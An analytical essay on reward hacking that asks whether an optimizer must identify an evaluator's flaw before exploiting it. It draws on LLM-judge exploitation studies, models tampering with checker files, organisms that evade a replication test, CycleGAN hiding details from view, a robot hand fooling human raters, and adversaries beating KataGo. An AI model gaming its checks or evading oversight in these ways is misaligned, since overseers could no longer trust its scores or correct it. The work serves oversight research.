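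g(π) = E[R(y)] − E[U(y)]

If one method can reach every policy that another can, its largest possible gap is, almost by definition, at least as big as the other's. It may still be less dangerous in practice, because it may not find the worst policy it can reach. Nobody has shown that real training can reach everything that prompting can.

How far a method moves the policy doesn't reliably show how much it exploits a flaw. In an example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the evaluator wrongly gives the second one a point, so the gap between average score and true value starts at one third. One method shifts the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280, and the gap falls to 0.15 because the policy has moved away from the flaw. Another method shifts them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which raises the gap to 0.40 with a divergence of only 0.013.

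If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, a policy at divergence d from the base can widen the gap by at most M√(d/2). If we substitute the best-of-n bound for d, this limit exceeds M once n reaches 20. The limit is then uninformative, because the gap can never widen by more than M anyway.

Wahi also uses an example with five outputs to show that the location of the flaw matters as much as the method. When the evaluator overrates two rare outputs, optimization helps at first. Best-of-n raises the average true value from 0.31 to about 0.68, but the value then falls towards 0.10 as the rarest output is selected in almost every draw. Reweighting reaches 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. A restricted family of policies, representing a limited prompt, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the rarest output. When the evaluator instead overrates the most common output, best-of-n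 and reweighting lower the average true value from the start. The restriction no longer helps, and the restricted family ends with a score of 0.87 and a true value of about 0.04.

These calculations use made-up numbers, and Wahi doesn't present them as evidence of how often language models go wrong. But they do support Wahi's claim that an optimizer can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, because nothing in the example could represent anything.

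The methods also give an overseer different things to examine. Selection leaves a pool of rejected candidates, and training leaves weights that are hard to interpret. A revised prompt is the easiest to read, but a reader might not guess that a few new words had more than tripled the judge's pass rate.

### Flaws that go unused

These methods can't exploit every error. If the grader adds the same two points to every answer, so that R(y) = U(y) + 2, then every possible answer belongs to a flaw by the definition used here, yet no process can exploit it. Best-of-n picks the same answer as before because the ranking hasn't changed, as Wahi points out. Reweighting multiplies every probability by the same extra factor, which cancels in the rescaling, and the constant adds nothing to the slope.

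In the policy-gradient update, the extra points raise r and the average score b equally, so they cancel out. Lambert explains that constants drop out because, for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the answer, the average of b · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) over the policy's answers is zero. Probabilities have to add up to one, so pushing every answer up equally changes none of them. A grader can also score some questions more generously than others without doing harm, if it is equally generous to every answer to the same question. A bonus for each sentence would not cancel out, because longer answers would get more of it.

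The effect of a flaw therefore depends on how much the evaluator overrates a behaviour compared with the alternatives, and on whether the policy produces that behaviour at all. A language model normally gives every finite string of text some positive probability, so in principle it can produce almost anything, but a string with a probability of one in a trillion will not in practice turn up in a training run.

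In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how well these two conditions predict which flaw a policy exploits. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some of the judges marked absurd answers correct, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the policy produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product the pattern's exposure.

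Left alone, the policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in the runs without any help it exploited none of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the patterns at various low rates. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in 6 of those 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's starting habits alone would have identified it in 2.

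For a fake answer to spread, the judge must accept it much more often than it accepts ordinary answers. In one of the extra runs, the researchers had predicted that the policy would adopt a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. The message never spread, because the judge was already accepting 26 percent of the policy's answers. This is probably also why the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. Honest attempts at those problems usually fail, so an accepted fake scores well above its group's average. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

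The exposure score has no term for what the policy understands. Two frequencies were enough to predict the first exploit, which is good evidence that training can work as Dai described. But the evidence comes from one small model and from patterns the researchers planted. A larger model might find flaws outside the 14 patterns, or reason its way to one it would otherwise hardly ever sample.

Models can sometimes learn to exploit a flaw through reinforcement learning without planted examples of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models a number puzzle in which they could also tamper with the files that checked the solution. A model with about 3 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while one with about 7 billion did so only after fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour. The smaller model mostly changed the target number to match a sum it could already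 reach, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60 percent. The larger one replaced the check with one that always passes, and its rate peaked at about 96 percent. A model's state before reinforcement learning can therefore affect both whether it exploits a flaw and which flaw it exploits.

The starting rate only partly explains how soon cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that cheats more before training can take longer to reach the point where half its attempts are cheating. The same starting policy can also reach that point at very different times if developers change the learning rate, the number of attempts or the order of the problems.

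## What counts as identifying a flaw?

Someone who accepts all these mechanisms can still defend the ordering claim. In the citation example, invented sources spread although nobody had noticed the flaw. The habit spread because it earned extra reward, not by luck. So perhaps, although no part of the training process identified the flaw, the process as a whole did so before exploiting it.

Whether this reply works depends on what "identify" means. People use the word for at least four situations, which differ in what they give an overseer to work with.

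### Four senses of the word

An agent *represents* a flaw if it has the thought that the evaluator errs on certain behaviours, or has something that plays the same role. The student who realises that the grader never looks sources up represents the flaw, and so does a policy that can reason from the same information. Both can apply what they know to new situations. If the student read that a librarian would now check every source, he would stop inventing them at once. If the grader started giving a point for quotations too, the student would probably start inventing those.

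An agent *depends* on a flaw if it behaves as it does because the flaw exists, even if it doesn't represent the flaw. A policy that has only learned to end its answers with a monograph would keep inventing monographs after reading the notice, until training with enough low scores removed the habit.

A flaw is *recorded* if someone could work it out from the stored answers and scores. If the policy invents a source in one answer in a thousand, and the first round of training uses 10,000 answers, the log will contain about ten invented sources, each with the extra point it earned. Anyone who compared the log with a library catalogue could find the flaw.

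An observer *diagnoses* a flaw by working out what it is, like the engineer who wrote that the grader doesn't look up sources. The observer then represents the flaw too, but from outside the training, which continues as before until somebody changes it.

If identifying a flaw just means depending on it, then an optimizer identifies every flaw it exploits, but this is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Identification in this sense begins when exploitation begins, so the overseer has no time between the two to respond.

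The reply is stronger if recording a flaw counts as identifying it. A process that learns from samples can strengthen a behaviour only after the policy has produced it and the evaluator has scored it, so the log always contains examples of the exploit before it becomes common. But the scores don't show which sources are invented, so the log is useful only to someone who has another way to find out. The information was also available before training began, since the grader's code matches text against a pattern and never looks anything up. Nobody would say the designers identified the flaw on the day they wrote that code, so having the information available isn't enough to count as identifying it.

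Gradient descent through a learned evaluator is a harder case, because the process measures how the evaluator responds to every small change. If the evaluator is a network that overrates bright images, the resulting policy depends on that flaw. The slopes provide more than a list of scores would, including some information about images that nobody has made yet. But they don't distinguish merit from error, so the process measures the evaluator very precisely without representing that it errs. To diagnose the flaw, somebody would have to show people pairs of images and find that they care much less about brightness than the network does.

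### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a similar puzzle in biology. Some ants carry dead ants out of the nest, which helps keep the colony healthy, but each ant only reacts to a chemical and has no concept of death or hygiene. Dennett noticed that people who learn this still think the behaviour has a reason, but they attribute the reason to evolution instead of the ant. He said that Mother Nature recognised the behaviour would be useful, by which he meant that nobody did. He called such reasons *free-floating rationales*, meaning reasons that natural selection tracks although nobody has them.

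The reply about training follows the same pattern. The policy turns out to be too simple to have noticed anything, so anyone giving this reply credits the training process with noticing the flaw instead.

Orchids that imitate female insects are an example of optimization exploiting a flaw. The flowers of some species smell very like a female bee or wasp. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next flower he mistakes for a female. The evaluator here is the male's recognition of females, and the flaw is everything he wrongly treats as one. Plants with a slightly more convincing scent got more visits and left more seeds, so the imitation improved over many generations.

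The orchid can't represent the male insect's mistake, because it has no nervous system. The male doesn't represent it either, or he would presumably fly on. Botanists identified the flaw long after the plants had come to depend on it. Natural selection may also shrink the flaw without anyone identifying it, if males that are harder to fool leave more offspring, but only after many males have wasted time on the flowers.

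Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, argues that comprehension is almost always optional in nature, and that competence comes first even in much of what people do. For example, adults use words competently before they notice how they use them.

Some critics think talk of free-floating rationales is misleading. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) calls the notion an unhelpful reification, meaning that it treats a way of speaking as a thing. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that "Mother Nature's beliefs" explain nothing, since natural selection simply does what it "desires". This criticism also applies to the claim that training believes the grader errs. The scores and the update rule are enough to predict what training will do, and adding the belief doesn't improve the prediction. Dennett's own view gives the ordering claim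 little support either, because he held that natural selection involves no representation at all.

Dennett makes it harder to separate representing something from depending on it. In his 2018 comment, he describes a range of creatures, from those that try actions blindly and repeat whatever brings a reward to those that first test their ideas on an internal model. A rat that falls ill after a meal can learn from that single experience to avoid the smell. Dennett sees this as a less demanding substitute for a model that involves more understanding, and says the rat is easy to trick because it relies so heavily on smell. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he also says that even engineers differ from natural selection only by degree, since some of them adopt whatever solution occurs to them.

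A trained policy could easily fall somewhere in this range. It might have an internal signal that roughly means "details don't matter here", which is active when it writes citations and in a few other places. An overseer who found the signal would have a clue but would still have to work out what the grader gets wrong.

### Honest laboratories

Unlike ants and orchids, scientists can think about what they are doing. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that selection can make research methods worse even if every scientist is honest. The evaluator is a hiring and promotion system that counts publications, and it overrates methods that produce many false findings.

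They tested the logic of this argument with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each laboratory has a *power*, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is real, and an *effort*, e, between 1 and 100, which is how much care it takes. Careful work is slow, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given time step is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Care also prevents false positives. A laboratory that tests a false hypothesis gets a positive result with probability

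α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random, and the one with the most publication credit starts a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the program 50 times, for a million steps each, and averaged the results.

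When they held effort constant and let power change, power and the false-positive rate both rose until every study gave a positive result. They considered this unrealistic, so they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change instead. Effort fell, and false findings came to dominate the literature. The formulas show why, if we compare the starting effort of 75 with the minimum of 1:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
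|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Publications per step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, and so its methods spread.

Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it from reaching its minimum, even when half of all studies repeated earlier work and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a publication. The highest-scoring laboratories were careless ones that had been lucky enough never to be caught.

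Smaldino and McElreath assumed that nobody in their model cheats or plans to exploit the count, so the model can't show that real scientists are honest. It shows that selection can produce this result without dishonesty. They think real science is probably a mixture, with some researchers responding to incentives deliberately and others sincerely using bad methods that happened to help their teachers' careers. They also point out that a cheat may invent a method that then spreads because it works. In that case, the inventor knew about the flaw, but everyone who copied the method depends on it without knowing about it.

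Smaldino and McElreath's historical evidence concerns a flaw that people had already diagnosed. A well-known paper warned in 1962 that psychology studies had too little statistical power, and others repeated the warning for decades. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011 and found an average power of only 0.24 for small effects, with no improvement over time. The people who understood the problem couldn't change what hiring committees counted. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* considers changes to the evaluator, such as having journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, so that negative findings earn credit too.

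The simulation itself contained an unnoticed mistake. Smaldino and McElreath had published the program's code with their paper, and in one place it used the initial replication rate for every laboratory instead of the laboratory's own rate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, found the mistake by having someone rewrite the program from the published description and comparing the two versions. With the mistake corrected, replication rises to nearly 100 percent of studies before falling again, instead of rising slowly to about 8 percent, but effort still collapses. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error. The faulty lines were public for about six years, which shows that a flaw can be recorded long before anyone diagnoses it.

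### Crashes that nobody understands

Software testers search for faults they don't yet understand. In *fuzzing*, they feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watch for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program's code and alter it further, which makes them selection processes. A fuzzer might generate a file whose 70,000-character song title crashes a music player. The saved file records the fault, but an engineer may still need an hour or a week to diagnose it.

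This supports Dai's side, because the search reaches the fault before anyone understands it. But it also partly supports the ordering claim. An attacker rarely wants just a crash. To take over the computer, he usually has to work out which part of memory the long title overwrites, put exactly the right data there and get around the operating system's protections. Random changes would almost never achieve all this, so he has to analyse the fault. A defender with the same file can analyse it too, and may only need to limit the length of titles.

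The difference is what earns the reward. If someone paid the fuzzer's owner for every crash, crashing the music player would itself be the exploit. The citation grader works this way, since it gives the full extra point for the first invented source. Taking over a computer requires many correct steps before any reward, which gives a big advantage to an attacker who understands what he is doing. But rewards for partial progress can make up for a lack of understanding, as they did for the programs that learned to add first a name and later a year.

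Fuzzing is also easier to supervise than training. A crash is obviously a failure, and the testers decided in advance to look for crashes. When a policy exploits an evaluator, the developers see a high score, just as they would if the policy had improved.

### Ascribing beliefs to a search

The defender might answer that a computation can know things without having anything like a human thought. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that people can sometimes correctly ascribe beliefs to machines, if they do so conservatively. Christiano later tried to ascribe beliefs much more generously. He wanted an overseer better informed than any simpler computation, including a whole training run, so he needed a way to say what a computation believes.

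Christiano suggested several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. An observer can put questions to it and treat its answers as beliefs. The observer can also assume that it has a goal and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. For example, a chess program's moves might suggest that it expects Black to win a certain line. A third way is to ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a number, and would have output 0 if the number hadn't been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano didn't choose one method. He wanted the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs ascribed by any reasonable method, which means, roughly, any method that doesn't do the hard work itself.

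Write O(X) for the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and S(X) for the estimate ascribed to the search. A person with expectations 𝔼 regards the overseer as better informed if

𝔼[X | Φ(O, S)] = 𝔼[O(X) | Φ(O, S)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of estimates. This means that whatever the person learns about how the overseer and the search disagree, they still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. Christiano calls an overseer *ascription universal* if it passes this test against every computation, when it has resources to match. He offered this as a preliminary definition, and it describes justified trust rather than a guarantee. A search might still trick the overseer by luck.

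Christiano knew that selecting among many computations could turn up one that tricks the overseer, and suggested applying the definition to the whole process, including the selection. If the search had identified the flaw, a universal overseer would then know about it too. But his methods don't ascribe that knowledge to the search. If we assume that training with the citation grader aims at a high score, its behaviour fits the belief that sources earn a point. If we assume that it aims at good answers, its behaviour fits the false belief that invented sources improve them. Testing which facts the training depends on doesn't show knowledge of the flaw either. Training would have gone differently if the grader had stopped rewarding citations, but exactly the same if all the monographs had been real.

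Likewise, the orchids' scent would have spread just as well if the males had benefited from their visits, and the careless laboratories would have multiplied just as fast if their extra findings had been true.

A universal overseer would therefore know that text formatted like a citation earns a point. Knowing this might well lead him to ask whether the cited books exist, but he would have to find the answer elsewhere.

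Christiano's main example avoids this difficulty. He imagines searching for a program that labels images and testing it on images whose labels are already known. If the program does well, that is evidence that its assumptions about the images are true, and the overseer should take them seriously. But when programs are selected for high scores from a flawed evaluator, success is evidence only about what the evaluator rewards.

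One commenter asked Christiano whether a program that converts images between formats has a belief about which format is better. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming there is a fact about what a system believes. Another commenter objected that the choice of interpretation then determines the belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that training *really* identified the flaw. An observer could interpret training as believing that the grader errs, but the observer would first have to do the hard work of finding the error.

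A different commenter made the more modest suggestion that knowing what a policy knows might help an overseer see that an action is bad. Suppose a large search finds an action that looks good but is bad, and developers train a policy to produce that action directly. The policy reaches it with much less computation than the search needed, so it must have learned some facts about the action. An overseer who knows what the policy knows would know these facts too.

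The policy must have learned something, but it may be very little. Picking one candidate out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, and a habit like "end with a monograph" can easily supply them without indicating what is wrong with the grader. In Dai's network example, a policy trained to repeat the successful measure would have learned something more helpful, namely which setting to change. An overseer who asked what that setting does could discover that half the traffic records no longer reach the detector.

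### What the overseer needs

In the original argument, the overseer's advantage comes from reading about a flaw that someone else found, as the inspector does in the forger's notebook. For this to work in training, the policy has to represent the flaw, not just depend on it.

The policy also has to represent the grader's mistake early enough for an overseer to prevent the exploitation. People often notice a habit only after they have formed it, and a policy might likewise start to represent the mistake only after the grader has rewarded thousands of fakes. An overseer who read that representation could still repair the grader, but the policy would already be exploiting the mistake.

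If the overseer diagnosed the flaw himself, he would be just as well protected, provided he could change the score. He could find the flaw by checking the log, reading the grader's code or visiting the library, whether or not the policy represents anything. But he would have to find it without the attacker's help, and training can continue while he looks.

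## Which exploits were found by systems that could not recognise them?

Researchers have reported many cases in which systems far too simple to represent a flaw exploited one. These systems include a circuit on a chip, evolved programs and game-playing networks. In most cases, people learned of the flaw only because a system was already exploiting it.

### A circuit with parts that were not connected

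One of the oldest examples is an electronic circuit that nobody designed. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used evolutionary search to configure a chip made of small logic cells that software can reprogram and reconnect. The goal was for 100 of these cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this couldn't be done. The cells had no clock to time the tones, and each one responds roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

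Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the 100 cells, and each generation had 50 candidates. A computer loaded every candidate into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was

(1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of 10 kHz readings) |

so a circuit scored well if its average voltage was very different for the two tones.

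The constants k₁ and k₂ correct for a flaw in how the equipment measured the two tones. With both set to 1, a circuit that just copied its input to its output got slightly different readings for each tone. Judging by Thompson's final constants, the difference was only about 0.7 percent, but the search still got stuck on these useless circuits, so he chose constants that gave them a score of zero.

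After this correction, the search ran for two to three weeks and produced a circuit that worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, he had a program hold one cell after another at a constant value and undo the change whenever performance suffered. The circuit used only 32 cells to tell the tones apart. Thompson also found cells that he couldn't hold constant without hurting performance, although no wired path led from them to the output. One of them was essential even though no other cell received the signal it computed. He suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

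The circuit did its job, so it is debatable whether this was an exploit. But Thompson had tested every candidate on the same patch of the same chip, at roughly the same temperature. An engineer would want a circuit that works on any chip of that type, and by that standard, circuits that relied on the peculiarities of one patch scored too high. When Thompson moved the final circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

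None of this surprised Thompson, who proposed testing future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures. He could predict what sort of flaw the search would exploit, but he couldn't say exactly how the finished circuit worked. The circuit received only a tone, so it had no information about how he scored it.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of their circuits scored well without generating any signal of its own. It worked as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified. It would presumably have failed in a room without computers. The score depended only on the output signal, not its source, and nothing in the circuit could represent that difference.

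### Software bugs that earned high scores

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from researchers who run evolutionary searches on computers. Many of them are exploits, including one from 1997, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake. Feldt evolved the software in a simulation, using a score that favoured smooth stops with little stress on the aircraft and pilot.

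Feldt expected this to take many generations, but the search almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the search, so he began to suspect the physics simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the force was sometimes too large a number for the simulator to store, and it rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress, so the simulator gave a perfect score to landings that would probably have torn the aircraft apart. The programs only controlled the brakes and contained no model of the simulator's arithmetic. Feldt didn't know about the overflow until he investigated the scores.

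GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search, scoring each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit such a repair.

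In a different GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate happened to delete the files. The scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers, so selection did not favour the one that had deleted them. The researchers noticed that many perfect scores had suddenly appeared, inspected the programs by hand, and found that they were still broken.

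The case that looks most like deliberate cheating involves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with each other. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run faster and so replicate faster. Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from increasing the replication rate, so whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

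The replication rates stayed constant for a while, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but the rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it gets through, it can replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

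The organisms didn't have to know about the test to behave like this, although we would conclude that a person who did so knew about it. They did respond to the test's inputs, which Thompson's circuit could not do. But mutation and selection can produce a rule like "stop if the input is this number" without any organism representing what the test is for, because the test removed fast organisms that lacked the rule. The later exploit was even simpler, since an organism that acts at random doesn't have to distinguish the test from the main environment.

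### Boats, shields and flowers

Neural networks have exploited scores in similar ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2018 collection to other kinds of machine learning with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new. In one of the best known, from 2016, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race.

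The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The policy learned to steer in circles in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets each time they came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. The policy had to respond to where the targets were and when they would return, but nothing in its training indicated that the goal was to win a race. The researchers could have found the flaw by thinking about the scoring, but they had no reason to look for it until they saw the boat's behaviour.

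Other researchers gave policies in the strategy game StarCraft II points for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies regenerate their shields, so the policies learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of finishing them off. In Pokémon Red, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded a policy for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, to encourage exploration. The policy left the first building but stayed in the starting town, in an area where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden found the reason by studying that area, and fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

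Gradient descent produced a subtler exploit in CycleGAN, a method researchers used to train networks to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The loss penalised differences between the original photograph and the one reconstructed from the map. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the reconstructions should have been missing many details. But in 2017, Chu and colleagues found that the network was encoding those details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, an area of plain grey on the map could turn back into a white roof with all its black dots in place. Training favoured this pattern because the loss rewarded both accurate reconstructions and maps that looked like maps, even though the network had no concept of secrecy.

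The evaluator can also be a person. In another experiment from 2017, people watched pairs of clips of a robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers noticed and added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. The policy could have learned to place the hand there without representing a person or a camera, as long as people preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, though Dharna and colleagues describe it as deceptively shaping what people see.

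Nobody has fully explained one of the exploits in the collection. In PAIRED, one network sets tasks for two learners and is rewarded according to how far the first outscores the second. When researchers tried this on a simulated robot, the network seemed to apply stronger forces to the second learner, although it was supposed to treat both fairly. They suspected that it could tell the learners apart by the situations each tended to get into, but never confirmed this.

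The collection also includes language models, but they are weaker examples here because they may be able to recognise the flaws they exploit.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Many of these evaluators were crude, and a careful reviewer might have found the flaw before the search did. This is much less plausible for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and that enthusiasts and professionals had been using since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They found two ways to win that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

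KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It can play directly from the network's suggestions or first search through possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than about 128 visits per move.

The adversary's score depended only on whether it won. This is a flawed measure of skill at Go because it overrates any style of play that KataGo answers badly. The researchers wanted the adversary to exploit such weaknesses, so this was not reward hacking, but the experiment still tests whether a search can exploit a weakness before anyone knows what it is. The researchers knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in so complex a game, but they didn't know what they were.

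Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It began with a random network, which would almost never beat a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as it won more often, and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

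The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't have access to its weights. When looking ahead, the adversary searched for good moves for itself and sampled KataGo's replies from the moves that KataGo's own network suggested.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The scattered stones kept KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary won on points.

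KataGo had trained under the rules by which it lost, and Wang and colleagues had turned off the features that imitate human play. This counts against the view, held by some people, that KataGo was following a human convention in which players agree at the end that such stones are dead and remove them. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. Exploiting the weakness didn't require a trained opponent, since an older version of KataGo without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. That also stopped when the researchers prevented early passing.

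They then repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary learned a completely different exploit. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
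| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo can take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The adversary used 600 visits, and more visits didn't help it.

The same adversary played at a novice's level against ordinary players. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, a beginner at Go, also beat it. In the games KataGo lost, its network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often until just before the adversary captured the ring.

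A Go expert on the team compared games from different stages of training. The early wins showed no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was trapping large groups that were about to run out of the empty neighbouring points they need to survive. By about 270 million steps, it was mostly capturing rings, but KataGo could still avoid the trap by searching. Towards 500 million steps, the adversary began to reliably set traps that took more moves to close, which were harder for KataGo's search to find. The elaborate exploit developed from simpler ones that already won games, much as the evolved programs could learn to add a name before they added a year.

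It is harder to say of this adversary than of Thompson's circuit that it couldn't recognise the flaw. The adversary could consult KataGo's network, so it could predict particular blunders. It could also judge who was winning much better than KataGo could. Near the end of each game in a sample of 250, the first adversary put its chance of winning at 98.6 percent on average, and it won 98.8 percent of the games. KataGo's network put its own chance above 99.5 percent in the same games.

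But predicting a move is different from representing it as a mistake. The adversary played like a novice, so it had no good standard for judging KataGo's moves, and it didn't need one to win. It won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

The Go expert did much better after studying the adversary's games. The expert set up a small group for the opponent to surround, surrounded the resulting ring, and secured the capture before the opponent defended. The expert also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Without computer help, the expert won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the trick against several more programs.

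This comparison is a little unfair to the adversary, because its search still modelled every opponent as KataGo. But we would expect this result if the adversary only depended on the flaw while the expert knew what it was, since someone who knows that Go programs misjudge rings can build a ring against any of them.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups of stones that form a ring, which are rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the state of the game almost the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and they traced the biggest differences to a few channels in one layer of its network. They thought these channels might be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. Attempts to repair the weakness have only partly succeeded.

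### How often does this happen?

Feldt's programs exploited an overflow that neither he nor the programs had identified, so a flaw does not always have to be identified before it is exploited. The collections provide very little evidence of how common such cases are. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers submitted results that had surprised them, and nobody counted the searches that used a flawed score without exploiting it.

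Lehman and colleagues say the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to reward and what they rewarded. This is an informed judgment about surprises, and it doesn't show what fraction of searches produce a surprise.

The collections could also make exploits look rarer or easier to catch than they are, because people can only report the exploits they notice. The CoastRunners boat was visibly on fire, and Feldt became suspicious because his scores were too good. If his evolved program had gained only a modest advantage from the overflow and otherwise braked sensibly, he might have published it as a success.

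How much the crude evaluators weaken the evidence depends on which flaws people could have found beforehand. An overseer who carefully read a test that accepts an empty list might well have fixed it in time. But Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it. An experienced programmer might check a simulator for overflows, but would have less reason to check whether a learner's enemies regenerate their shields.

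The Go study is stronger evidence in some ways. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they measured the result over thousands of games. Their success shows that a superhuman evaluator can have a serious weakness that nobody identifies in years of study. But they trained the adversary to find weaknesses in an opponent that couldn't adapt, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Ordinary training might have found the same weaknesses much more slowly, or not at all.

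## Do language models recognise a flaw before they learn to use it?

Thompson's circuit and the Go adversary couldn't think about an evaluator's mistakes, but a language model can. If someone showed a current model the citation grader's code, it would probably notice that the program never looks anything up. A policy with this ability might notice the flaw and then exploit it, as a student would. It might also learn to invent monographs without using the ability, in the way Dai described.

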